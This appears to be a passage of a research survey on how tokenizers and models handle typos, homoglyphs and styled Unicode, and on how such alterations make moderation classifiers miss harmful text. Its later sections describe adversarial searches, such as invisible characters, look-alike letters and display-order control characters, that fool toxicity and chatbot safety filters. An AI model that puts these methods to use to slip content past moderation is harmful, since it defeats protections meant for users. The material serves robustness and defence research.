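The "noise" category contains slips to a neighbouring key, swapped or missing letters, missing spaces, and characters misread by scanning software. "Unicode styling" replaces ordinary letters with circled, double-struck, superscript or similar forms. The table shows six of the fourteen tokenizers and the average of all fourteen.

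| Tokenizer | Entries on its list | English noise | Non-English noise | Unicode styling | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
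| Average of fourteen | | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Styled letters cause by far the largest average drop, more than three times that for English typing errors. Circled and otherwise enclosed letters lower performance by 0.67, leaving it close to guessing, although people can read most of these characters easily. The drop from noise is usually larger outside English, but it varies by language. Neighbouring-key slips cause a drop of 0.18 in both English and Italian, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi. The largest drop from noise, 0.53, is for Chinese questions written in Latin letters with the spaces removed.

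XGLM is the exception on styled text because its tokenizer first applies NFKC, a normalisation that turns most styled letters back into plain ones. XGLM had the largest drop of the fourteen models, 0.53 against an average of 0.45, on a separate group of styles, such as upside-down letters or hyphens between letters, most of which NFKC cannot undo. Its advantage therefore comes from a rule that the developers wrote in advance and is limited to the styles that rule covers.

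TokenMonster's result is more surprising because it has the lowest average drop in a test covering five languages, although its developer built its small token list from English text alone. TokenMonster uses one token for *hello* with or without a space in front, while most tokenizers have two. It also checks the text ahead before choosing where to split. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency helps because the model receives fewer versions of each word.

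The measure also favours TokenMonster somewhat, because a relative drop does not reflect a low starting score. TokenMonster's model answered only 76 per cent of the plain questions correctly across all subjects and languages, the lowest of the fourteen. Applying the English noise drops to the plain English scores gives about 79 per cent correct answers for TokenMonster and 85 per cent for Llama 3.2. A classifier's operator would probably prefer Llama 3.2, even though its accuracy drops by a larger proportion.

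Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the model with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer from two other random starting points. The average drops for the three versions were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Thirteen of the fourteen tokenizers have averages between 0.22 and 0.27, so chance could account for much of the order among them, but TokenMonster's average is clearly outside that range.

The choice of questions may inflate the drops slightly. Altıntaş and colleagues selected questions that over 70 per cent of the same models answered correctly, so almost any change to the wording would turn some right answers into wrong ones. Rewording an English question without introducing errors produced an average drop of 0.08. Part of the 0.15 drop for English noise may therefore have little to do with spelling.

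Token counts can also mislead. Replacing *week* with *weak* in the question about the number of days made six of the fourteen models fail. Each word has its own token, so the edit changes only one token. The new token is well trained but has a different meaning.

### How much size and training help

Altıntaş and colleagues tested whether larger models show a smaller drop by training versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The average drops were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. They conclude that size matters little and that the tokenizer is the dominant factor.

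The averages combine kinds of input that responded differently to model size. For English noise, the drop was 0.20 in the smallest model, 0.15 in the middle one and 0.09 in the largest. For non-English noise, it was 0.26, 0.24 and 0.14. For Unicode styling, it stayed almost level at 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60. The largest model, trained on the same kind of text as the smallest, coped much better with typing errors but no better with styled letters. One likely reason is that the training text contains many typing errors and very few words in circled letters.

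Released models that use the same tokenizers support this interpretation. Qwen3-8B-Base, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored slightly higher with English noise (a drop of −0.03), while the small model that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with the Qwen 3 tokenizer lost 0.16. Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the small model with the same tokenizer. The released models differ from the fourteen small ones in training data, size and training length, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. It does show that a model can read misspelt words even when its tokenizer breaks them up. Styled text remained difficult, with drops of 0.30 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.53 for Llama-3.2-3B.

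Comparing the fourteen models can show that the choice of tokenizer matters, but not which feature of the tokenizer is responsible, because the tokenizers differ in several ways at once: the size of their token lists, the method and text used to build them, and how they treat spaces and numbers. Altıntaş and colleagues accept this limitation in order to test tokenizers that people actually use. They also had to keep the questions very easy so that small models without instruction training could answer them, and they didn't test longer written answers.

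### When the letters stay the same and only the cuts change

A misspelling changes both the letters of a word and where the tokenizer cuts it. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed only the cuts, which is possible because a tokenizer's list usually allows several ways to write a word. The single letters and the six merged units above can compose *doctor* in eleven ways, including *do*–*ct*–*or* and *d*–*o*–*c*–*t*–*or*. The tokenizer always produces the whole word as one unit, so the other ten ways never appear in the data of a model trained on its output.

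Zheng and colleagues gave such unused sequences to three models on twenty tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. The models had undergone *instruction tuning*, which is further training on requests paired with good answers. In one condition the researchers randomly split the normal tokens into smaller ones, and in the other they split the text into single characters. They computed how much of its normal score each model kept.

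Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4 per cent of its normal scores when questions were cut at random and 90.8 per cent when they were cut into single characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7 and 79.4 per cent, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1 and 62.0 per cent. Qwen also had the best normal scores, and finer cuts generally did more harm. These are large disturbances because they affect the whole question, while a typing error usually affects one word. On one set of easy science questions, cutting into single characters lowered Qwen's score from 94.4 to 90.8 per cent and OLMo's from 85.4 to 36.4 per cent.

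Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could use token sequences that were absent from its training, and some tasks even became easier with them. When Zheng and colleagues split words into letters, the model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent. Its tokenizer groups the digits of a long number from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100–000–0. Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent.

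Base models, which have no instruction tuning, at first seemed unable to do this. When Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama a request split into single characters, the models wrote garbled text. One answer to a recipe request began "I aam glade tio hear". At most about 32 per cent of the words these models wrote were among the 10,000 most common in English.

Zheng and colleagues traced the change to the first stage of instruction tuning, then repeated that stage on a small Llama model with parts of the procedure removed. The model still wrote fluently when they replaced the usual markers around request and answer with the words "Question" and "Answer". When they removed the separation between request and answer, the model failed, and the share of common words in its answers fell from 79 to 7 per cent. It also did badly when they cut ordinary answers in two and trained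 it to continue the first half, so the separation helped only when the first part was a request and the second an answer to it.

The base models could read the unusual token sequences. When asked to repeat a word split into unusual tokens, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 90.8 per cent of cases and the instruction-tuned version in 92.0. Zheng and colleagues then showed each model a misspelt word split in the normal way next to the correct spelling split in an unusual way, and asked which was misspelt. The base model chose correctly in 48.2 per cent of cases and the tuned model in 55.8, where guessing would give 50. They suggest that both versions mistake the unusual splits for spelling errors. A base model is trained to continue a text in the same manner, so it produces more errors, while a tuned model has learned to answer in clean text whatever the request looks like.

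The base models' garbled writing may matter little for classification, because a classifier outputs a label. The test by Altıntaş and colleagues is closer to classification, since a model only has to give the correct answer the highest probability of four options. On that test, instruction tuning made almost no difference to how much English noise hurt Llama-3.1-8B, whose score fell by 0.07 without tuning and 0.08 with it.

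### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Zheng and colleagues found that some models perform almost as well when every token in a question changes, while Altıntaş and colleagues found clear losses from a few altered characters. The main difference is that Zheng and colleagues changed only where the text was split into tokens. The tokens still spelt the original words, so a model that has learned its tokens' spellings can recover those words.

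Learning how tokens are spelled helps models even with ordinary text. Zheng and colleagues cite GPT-2, whose tokenizer keeps *dictionary* whole but splits *dictionaries* into *diction* and *aries*. The two forms share no token, and spelling is a general way to relate such pairs. For a misspelling such as *doctro*, the model must also match the spelling to a slightly different word. For a homoglyph or a styled letter, the model also needs a mapping from the unfamiliar character to the ordinary letter it stands for.

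Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It lost about 21 per cent of its score when Zheng and colleagues split all the text into single characters. In the other study, it lost 8 per cent from English noise and 50 per cent from Unicode styling. The studies used different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but styling seems to do much more harm than splitting text into single characters, even though a person can read both versions.

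Differences between the models also explain some of the gap. Zheng and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters and long training, while the other fourteen are small and were trained much less. Putting spaces between all the letters of a question lowered the scores of those fourteen by 0.64 on average, nearly as much as guessing would, although the letters and their order were unchanged. The ability to combine letters into words seems to depend on how strong the model is.

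### Models that read bytes

A list of word pieces can turn a small change of spelling into a large change of input, but developers can build models that work on bytes instead. ByT5, a design published in 2022, has 256 tokens for the possible bytes and three special tokens. For such a model, *doctro* contains the same six units as *doctor*, with the last two swapped.

The advantage in the tests varies with the type of error. The model that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with ByT5's tokenizer lost only 0.06 from English spelling mistakes, against an average of 0.14. Its loss from noise was closer to the average, at 0.14 against 0.15 in English and 0.18 against 0.21 in the other languages. It lost 0.17 from swapped letters and similar typing errors, slightly more than the average of 0.15, and 0.69 from spaces between the letters, also more than the average. Having stable units clearly does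 not teach a model which word a misspelling stands for.

When Altıntaş and colleagues put homoglyphs (look-alike letters) into English questions, the model with ByT5's tokenizer lost only 0.06. The average loss over all tokenizers was also low, at 0.11. The byte-level model's small loss is surprising because a Cyrillic о has no byte in common with a Latin o.

Unicode styling lowered the same model's score by 0.53, probably more than homoglyphs did because it leaves less of the word intact. One Cyrillic о in *doctor* changes a single letter and leaves five of the original bytes. The double-struck *𝕕𝕠𝕔𝕥𝕠𝕣* has 24 bytes, none of which occurs in the ordinary spelling. All six letters begin with the same three bytes, F0 9D 95, and differ only in the fourth. A byte-level model can represent this word without loss, but the sequence will be unfamiliar unless similar words appeared in its training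 data. By the same reasoning, a sender who replaced every letter that has a Cyrillic lookalike would do more harm than the low homoglyph figures suggest.

### The cost of longer sequences

Byte-level input is also longer than subword input. Altıntaş and colleagues counted 4.40 tokens per English word for ByT5 and 1.26 for the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. A transformer compares every position in a text with the others, so a sequence 3.5 times as long needs about twelve times as many comparisons. The gap is wider in Farsi, at 7.72 tokens per word against 1.94, because each letter in the Arabic script takes two bytes.

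A fixed number of training tokens therefore covers less text at the byte level. With roughly 100 billion tokens each, the byte-level model was trained on 100 gigabytes of text and the Llama 3.2 version on 452. This may be one reason why the byte-level model answered only 80 per cent of the plain questions correctly, compared with an average of 84.

Newer designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes into *patches*. A large network processes one vector per patch, and a small one handles the individual bytes. The best known is the Byte Latent Transformer of 2024, which uses a separate small model to set where each patch begins. Its developers trained versions with up to eight billion parameters and reported that it could match models that use ordinary tokens.

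The billion-parameter version has shown no clear advantage on unusual spellings. In the test by Altıntaş and colleagues, it lost 0.06 from English noise, 0.23 from noise in other languages and 0.61 from Unicode styling. Llama-3.2-1B, which uses ordinary tokens, lost 0.08, 0.18 and 0.59. Bolmo-1B, a more recent byte-level model, lost 0.23 from English noise, more than any of the fourteen small models. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that a model that learns how to group bytes has in effect learned a tokenizer, and may be just as sensitive to patterns that were rare in training.

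Two independent researchers, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), made a more closely matched comparison in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*. They trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same ten billion bytes in the same order. One read patches of four bytes, and the other read tokens from a list of 8,000. They scored each model's predictions of new text in bits per byte, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each byte that came next. Lower is better. The token model scored 0.916 and the byte model 0.963, a gap of about 5 per cent. After the first two billion bytes, the gap had been more than twice as large.

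After the same extra training, the byte model got 53.7 per cent correct on tasks such as reversing a word or counting its letters, compared with 40.0 per cent for the token model. The token model recalled more facts, 16.5 per cent against 7.0. Grouping had removed most of the byte model's extra computation, so it needed only about 2 per cent more than the token model per byte of training text.

These results come from one pair of models, and Maliyawala and Lisal did not test misspelt text. They also gave the byte embeddings different starting values from the token embeddings, which may account for part of the gap. Passage length can distort such comparisons. On computer code, the token model scored 0.600 when both models received the same stretch of text. When it received longer passages than it had trained on, it scored 0.843 and appeared worse than the byte model.

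Fixed patches can bring back the original problem in another form. In "the doctor is in", the second patch of four bytes is *doct*. Replacing the first *o* in *doctor* with a Cyrillic о adds one byte and shifts every later letter by one place, so the third patch changes from *or i* to *tor* and a space. Every patch from there to the end of the text is different, unless other changes restore the alignment. The small network in Maliyawala and Lisal's model still receives the individual bytes, but the vectors that go into the large network change.

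### Token vectors built from bytes

Shravan proposes a compromise that keeps the ordinary tokenizer and its short sequences but builds each token's embedding from its bytes. Let token $i$ consist of the bytes $b_1, \dots, b_m$. The method computes

$$u_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} e_{b_j} \otimes p_j$$

where $e_{b_j}$ marks which byte it is, $p_j$ marks its position in the token, and $\otimes$ combines the two so that every pair of byte and position has its own place in the vector. It then scales the result and multiplies it by a matrix that the model learns.

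Tokens that share bytes in the same positions now start out with similar vectors. All four bytes of *doct* match the start of *doctor*, and the cosine similarity of their vectors $u$ is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 6} \approx 0.82$. If *doctor* is misspelled as *doctro* and split into *doct* and *ro*, the vector of the first token is therefore still close to that of *doctor*. The method also gives a rare token a usable vector from its bytes alone, although the model must still learn what the token means.

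To test this, Shravan trained small models of 124 million parameters, some with ordinary embeddings and some with the new ones, and compared their predictions for 110 prompts with and without a single typing error. The most likely next token stayed the same in 47.3 per cent of cases with ordinary embeddings and in 55.5 per cent with the new ones. The gain is modest and the set of prompts is small, and a single typing error still changed the most likely token in almost half of the cases with the new embeddings.

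Words that look alike also get similar vectors, even when their meanings differ. *Compute* and *commute* differ in only one of their seven bytes, so their vectors are close and the later layers have to separate them. The method does not help with homoglyphs, because it also relies on bytes.

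## How unfamiliar input turns into a wrong label

Consider an invented filter that decides whether a message is harmful. It adds up one learned number, or *weight*, for each token in the message, together with a fixed number called the *bias*:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i, \qquad p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Softmax converts a filter's scores for "harmful" and "harmless" into probabilities. Suppose "harmless" always scores 0, and the score for "harmful" is a bias of −2 plus the weights of the message's tokens. One decisive word has a weight of +4, and every other token has a weight of 0. A message with the decisive word scores +2, which gives a probability of 0.88, so the filter labels it harmful. If a misspelling splits the word into pieces with no learned weight, only the bias is left. The score drops to −2 and the probability to 0.12, so the filter labels the message harmless,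 although people can still read it.

Training would produce these numbers if 88 per cent of the training messages with the decisive word were harmful, and 12 per cent of those without it. When the word is misspelled, the filter gives the message the same score as one that never contained the word.

### The default label

A classifier's *default label* is the label it gives text with no evidence it can use. The invented filter's default is "harmless". Most filters for spam, abuse or threats probably have the same default, because such messages are rare in most collections of text. If an unusual spelling only removes evidence, these filters should err mostly by missing harmful messages. An ordinary harmless message has no evidence to lose, so the invented filter scores it −2 with or without the misspelling.

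Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. A probability threshold of 0.1 catches the misspelt message but also flags every message without an informative word.

The default matters less when a message contains several pieces of evidence. With two decisive words the score is +6, and misspelling one still leaves +2. A short message that depends on a single word is much easier to mislabel. The default also depends on the training data. If half of the film reviews in a corpus are favourable, the bias will be close to 0, and losing the evidence leaves the classifier undecided.

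Two experiments that replaced letters with look-alikes fit this account. Eger and colleagues (2019) found that 24.1 per cent of toxic comments scored lower after the change, while only 3.2 per cent of harmless ones scored higher. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that the detection rate of a machine-written text detector fell from 100 to 59 per cent.

### When the alteration itself affects the score

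An altered spelling can also cause a false alarm by removing evidence that a message is harmless. Suppose someone quotes an insult in order to report it, and the invented filter has learned a weight of −3 for the word *reported*. The score is −2 + 4 − 3 = −1, and the filter correctly lets the message through. If the sender misspells *reported*, the score rises to +2 and the filter flags the message.

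The new pieces can also have weights of their own. Sun and colleagues showed that the misspelling *asssembly* produces the token *ass*, which a filter for abusive language may well have learned to count as evidence of abuse.

A classifier can also learn to treat unusual characters as evidence of harm if they appeared mostly in harmful training examples. Suppose the invented filter has learned a weight of +3 for a Cyrillic letter inside an English word. It then catches a harmful message whose decisive word contains such a letter, because the message scores +1, but it also wrongly flags any harmless message with a Cyrillic letter inside a word, which gets the same score. A safety filter for chatbots described in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) wrongly flagged 13.9 per cent of harmless requests with altered text, compared with 1.6 per cent of unaltered ones.

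Large language models contain a signal that a classifier could use in this way. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, gave four open models Korean exam questions with and without typing errors. To tell the two sets apart, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the model's internal vectors. They tested the probe on kinds of error absent from its training. Given one question with errors and one without, the probe would rank the pair correctly in 90 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

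The spelling errors shifted the model's internal vectors in much the same direction whether or not it answered correctly. A neural classifier's last step is usually to take a weighted sum of the numbers in such a vector. If misspellings are more common under one label in the training data, the classifier can therefore learn to count a misspelling as evidence for that label, whatever the misspelt word means.

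### Damaged words inside a transformer

The invented filter loses a damaged word, but a transformer still processes the word's pieces. Each layer of a transformer computes *attention*, a set of numbers that determine how much each token contributes to the new vectors of the others. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in four open models with seven to nine billion parameters and found that the pieces of misspelt words often received a larger share of the attention than their share of the text.

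This attention is partly useful. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the attention given to tokens with unusual vectors, accuracy fell further, by up to 31 percentage points on arithmetic word problems. The models evidently recover some of the intended meaning from the pieces.

Zhu and colleagues then ran the models on misspelt problems while copying in parts of the computation from the correctly spelt versions. Copying only the attention made three of the four models significantly worse than no repair. Copying only the token embeddings clearly helped one model. Copying both recovered 45 to 71 per cent of the lost accuracy in three of the models. Each test used only 100 problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The results suggest that a misspelling affects both the information a word carries and how the model combines it with the rest of the text.

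The effect of a misspelling depends heavily on where it occurs, as we would expect from the invented filter. Zhu and colleagues used word problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Swapping neighbouring characters in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while doing the same in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Some damage to the relevant part would also mislead a person. Among problems the models had solved in their original form, 77 per cent of the answers became wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33 per cent otherwise. If 48 becomes 84, a reader cannot recover the original number. Losses on arithmetic therefore overstate how badly the models handle text that people can still read.

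### A search for the worst alteration

Spelling errors that occur by chance often miss the decisive word, but a sender who can test a classifier repeatedly can look for an alteration that hits it. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, automated such a search. They published the work as a preprint and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. They considered only alterations that a reader would not notice:

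- invisible characters
- homoglyphs
- control characters that make software display text in a different order from the stored one
- extra characters that a control character removes from the display

Boucher and colleagues tested eight systems from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Each system translated text, detected toxic comments, judged whether one sentence follows from another, found names or labelled emotions. For each text, a program that could see only the system's output generated many versions with up to five alterations and kept those that changed the output most. The researchers kept the search short, so a longer one would probably have done more damage.

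In one example, a toxicity score fell from 96.8 to 8.2 per cent although the insult looked the same on screen. In a test on 250 toxic comments from Wikipedia, three of the four kinds of alteration lowered the performance of IBM's classifier by up to 75 per cent. Because all the comments were toxic, the test could show which ones the classifier missed, but not whether it would wrongly flag harmless comments.

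Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or on the systems for names and emotions. Boucher and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the tokenizers discarded these characters. If so, the altered strings could be absent from the training data and still reach the model as ordinary text.

Boucher and colleagues also tried to obtain particular labels, and their results show that the default-label account is incomplete. One system assigned each text one of six emotions, and they used the program to try to obtain all six. If alterations could only make the system assign a fixed default, each text could receive only its original label or the default, and the success rate could be at most two in six, or 33 per cent. In the experiment, it reached 79.2 per cent.

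For pairs of sentences with three possible labels, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 67 per cent. The search reached 80.0 per cent with access to the probabilities and 79.6 per cent with access to only the label.

A likely explanation is that the search can choose which words to alter. If a text contains one joyful and one angry word, making the angry word unrecognizable leaves the joyful one to determine the label. Altered words can also produce tokens with misleading associations. In 2021, Google Translate translated *paypal*, spelled with one Cyrillic а, as папа, the Russian for "dad".

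Which characters a sender can use also depends on how the message is sent. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of text-message filters, found that homoglyphs and invisible characters reached the recipient's phone intact, but the sender's messaging app corrupted the control character that changes the display order.

### Current models as classifiers

Recent results with ordinary typing errors vary widely between models. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to classify requests to a voice assistant using sixty labels, such as setting an alarm, without training on that task. The researchers randomly replaced, inserted and deleted characters in 500 requests, then compared the 28 models that had labelled more than 30 per cent of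 the original requests correctly.

The errors lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.7 points for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The largest drop was 25.9 points, for a version of Qwen trained to write out its reasoning. Ganesh and colleagues limited every answer to 20 tokens, which could have cut off that model's reasoning before it gave a label. Converting the requests to lower case changed no model's accuracy, and swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average.

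High accuracy on clean text did not guarantee robustness to typing errors. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored highest on the original requests, at 71.8 per cent, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4. With typing errors, the figures imply scores of about 60 and 61 per cent. Ganesh and colleagues used only one random set of errors, so they caution against treating the 1.3-point loss as a general property of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

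Deliberate changes to the shape of characters also affect much larger models. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on moderating Chinese text in which the parts of characters were written separately or replaced with similar shapes from other scripts. For example, 加 (add) consists of 力 and 口, which closely resemble the Japanese letters カ and ロ. People could still read the altered text. Two annotators who were shown altered characters without any context named the original in 99 per cent of cases.

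The test contains 980 texts, which the models received both as characters and, where possible, as images. Over 176,916 comparisons between an original and its altered version, the share of harmful texts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. The models kept 75.7 per cent of the correct decisions they had made on the original texts.

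Wang and colleagues also marked the words that determine each text's label, such as an insult or the name of the group it targets. Altering only these words did more harm than altering only the surrounding text, and altering both did the most. This fits the invented filter, in which losing a word matters only if it has a nonzero weight, such as +4.

The idea that classifiers default to "harmless" fits the false alarms less well, since they rose almost as much as the misses. Wang and colleagues counted texts with an unclear target or meaning as "not harmful", and altering such a text may easily change the classifier's decision. Other false alarms may occur because the alteration damages the context or because the classifier treats odd characters as suspicious.

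Altering the text made the models' decisions less stable as well as less accurate. Almost a quarter of the decisions that were correct on the original text became wrong on the altered text, but overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right.

A 4.7-point increase in false alarms can matter more to an operator than a 6.1-point increase in misses. If 100 of 10,000 altered messages were harmful, the model would miss about 6 more harmful messages and wrongly flag about 465 more harmless ones. Where people alter text mainly to get abuse past a filter, a larger share of the altered messages would be harmful, so misses would matter more.

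### Current models on questions and reasoning

Other recent studies measure whether a model answers questions correctly. Many use multiple-choice questions, which resemble classification because the answer is one of a few options. However, choosing the right option usually requires knowledge or several steps of reasoning, so the accuracy losses don't translate directly into errors by a spam filter.

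In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice tests in several ways. Word-level changes, such as typing errors, extra spaces and words run together, lowered models' scores by 6.5 to 9.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points, about as much as an open Llama model with eight billion parameters. Each figure is the loss from the most damaging kind of word-level change, averaged over the six tests, so a typical typing error lowers scores by less. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2 per cent.

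Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword the questions, which produced new strings made of ordinary words. The six open models lost at most 1.2 points on these, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4, but GPT-5 lost 5.7. For most of these models, new combinations of familiar words did much less harm than new spellings of those words. The results may slightly understate the harm from new combinations, because a language model's rewording can make a question plainer than the original.

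Zhu and colleagues found larger losses when they introduced random errors into a tenth of the words. They tested four open models on reading, everyday reasoning and arithmetic. Hitting a neighbouring key lowered scores by 11 to 15 points on average, and swapping two characters lowered them by 13 to 17. Adding filler words such as "um" made almost no difference, so longer text alone could not explain the losses.

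A smaller test suggests that the kind of error matters more than how many pieces it creates. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B arithmetic problems with errors typical of scanning software. These errors split words into more pieces than swapped characters did, but accuracy fell only from 95 to 91 per cent, whereas swaps lowered it to 79 per cent. Zhu and colleagues argue that scanning errors leave pieces of a familiar kind. Changed numbers may also be part of the reason, because neither kind of error lowered accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions.

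In Korean, a typing error can be hard to detect even when it changes the meaning. Each Korean syllable is a block of two or more letters, so leaving out one letter can turn 감 into 가, another correct syllable. Lee and Lee put five kinds of error into 35,030 exam questions, affecting between 5 and 25 per cent of the syllables or spaces. At the highest rate, the accuracy of the four models they tested fell by up to 10.0 points. Leaving out spaces had hardly any effect, although it makes Korean harder for people to read.

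### Random errors, deliberate search and stronger models

The studies choose their alterations in different ways, which affects what their results say about a classifier in use:

| Study | What the models do | How the alteration is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ganesh and colleagues | classify requests | one random set of typing errors |
| Wang and colleagues | classify harmful text | fixed rules, with readability checked by people |
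| Romanou and colleagues | answer questions, write code, solve problems | several kinds of change, with the most damaging kind reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | answer questions, solve problems | random errors in a set share of words |
| Lee and Lee | answer questions | random errors in a set share of syllables or spaces |
| Boucher and colleagues | classify, translate, find names | a separate search for each text |

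Only the search by Boucher and colleagues comes close to measuring robust accuracy, which counts a text as a failure if any allowed alteration changes its label. Romanou and colleagues report results for the kind of change that lowers accuracy most across a whole test, but the worst kind may differ from question to question. Their figures therefore understate how much a search could lower accuracy.

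A small average loss in these studies is therefore little protection against a sender who keeps trying. If each misspelling had a 6 per cent chance of changing a message's label, at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed 71 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some messages keep their label under almost every misspelling and others change label on the first attempt.

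Larger models usually cope somewhat better with random errors, though a roughly eightfold increase in size brings only modest gains. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, word-level changes lowered scores by 9.3 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, 8.5 for one with 8 billion and 7.5 for one with 32 billion. For Llama 3.1, the drop shrank from 9.4 points with 8 billion parameters to 7.1 with 70 billion. But when Lee and Lee changed the order of letters within syllables, a Korean model with 7.8 billion parameters had a larger drop than its 2.4-billion-parameter counterpart.

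Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. Typos from hitting neighbouring keys lowered the score by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 with it, while swapped characters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7. They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. However, each of the four tests had only 100 questions. If the answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between 9.3 and 14.7 is about 3.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The results give no sign that reasoning reduces the damage from typos, but they are weak evidence that it increases it.

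Written reasoning can raise a model's accuracy on misspelt text while widening the gap between its accuracy on correctly spelt and misspelt text. When GPT-4o answered arithmetic problems directly, it got 42 per cent of the original problems right and 40 per cent of those with swapped characters. When it wrote out its steps, it got 90 and 70 per cent right, so the gap grew from 2 to 20 points. Written reasoning also helped in the Korean tests, and Lee and Lee kept a substantial part of the gain by using it only for questions in which their probe detected an error.

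The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.5, came out before September 2026, and later models may do better. But a larger model or more reasoning cannot recover a number that a typo has changed into another number.

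## Adding altered spellings to the training data

Developers can add unusual spellings to the training data through *data augmentation*, in which a program makes altered copies of the labelled examples and each copy keeps the label of its original. The developers choose a *noise model*, which is the rule for altering text (such as swapping neighbouring letters), and a rate, such as one word in ten. They also decide whether to use altered text in the model's first training on general text, in later training on labelled examples, or in both.

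In the invented filter of the previous section, a misspelling split the decisive word into pieces with a weight of zero. If the training data include harmful messages with that misspelling, training gives the pieces a positive weight, and the filter then catches other messages that contain them. It may also flag harmless words that contain the same pieces. The program that alters the spellings should change harmful and harmless examples at the same rate, or the filter may learn to treat any misspelling as a sign of harm.

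The original label is correct for an altered copy only if the meaning is unchanged. If the program changes "not good" to "now good" in an unfavourable review, the copy has the wrong label.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss $L(f(x_i), y_i)$ over the examples. If $q(x_i)$ is the distribution of altered versions that the noise model produces, augmentation minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(x_i)}\, L\left(f(x'), y_i\right)$$

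*Adversarial training* replaces this average with the worst case, taken over the set $A(x_i)$ of allowed alterations:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} L\left(f(x'), y_i\right)$$

Adding random noise is meant to lower average error, while adversarial training is meant to raise robust accuracy. Both methods can cover only a tiny part of the possible strings. If each sentence is altered anew in each of ten passes over the data, the model is trained on only ten altered versions of it. Augmentation can work well only if what the model learns from those ten versions also applies to the rest.

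### What one kind of error teaches about the others

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on systems that translate French, German and Czech talks into English. They presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2018. They altered the text in five ways:

- *swap* exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word (*noise* becomes *nosie*)
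- *middle* shuffles all letters except the first and last (*nisoe*)
- *random* shuffles all the letters (*iones*)
- *keyboard* replaces one letter with a neighbouring key (*noide*)
- *natural* replaces a word with a misspelling that people had made, taken from Wikipedia's edit histories and essays by language learners

These alterations are heavy. The artificial ones changed every word long enough for the rule to apply, and the natural ones changed 40 to 51 per cent of the words in the test text.

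Belinkov and Bisk measured quality in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one. Systems trained on clean text did very badly on altered spellings. One that used byte-pair encoding fell from 34.2 to 3.4 on German text with swapped letters and to 0.6 on text with keyboard errors. A German speaker translated a passage with shuffled letters without trouble.

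They then trained a model that builds each word's vector from its letters, replacing the clean training text with altered text. The table gives its scores for French:

| Training text | Clean test | Swap | Middle | Random | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
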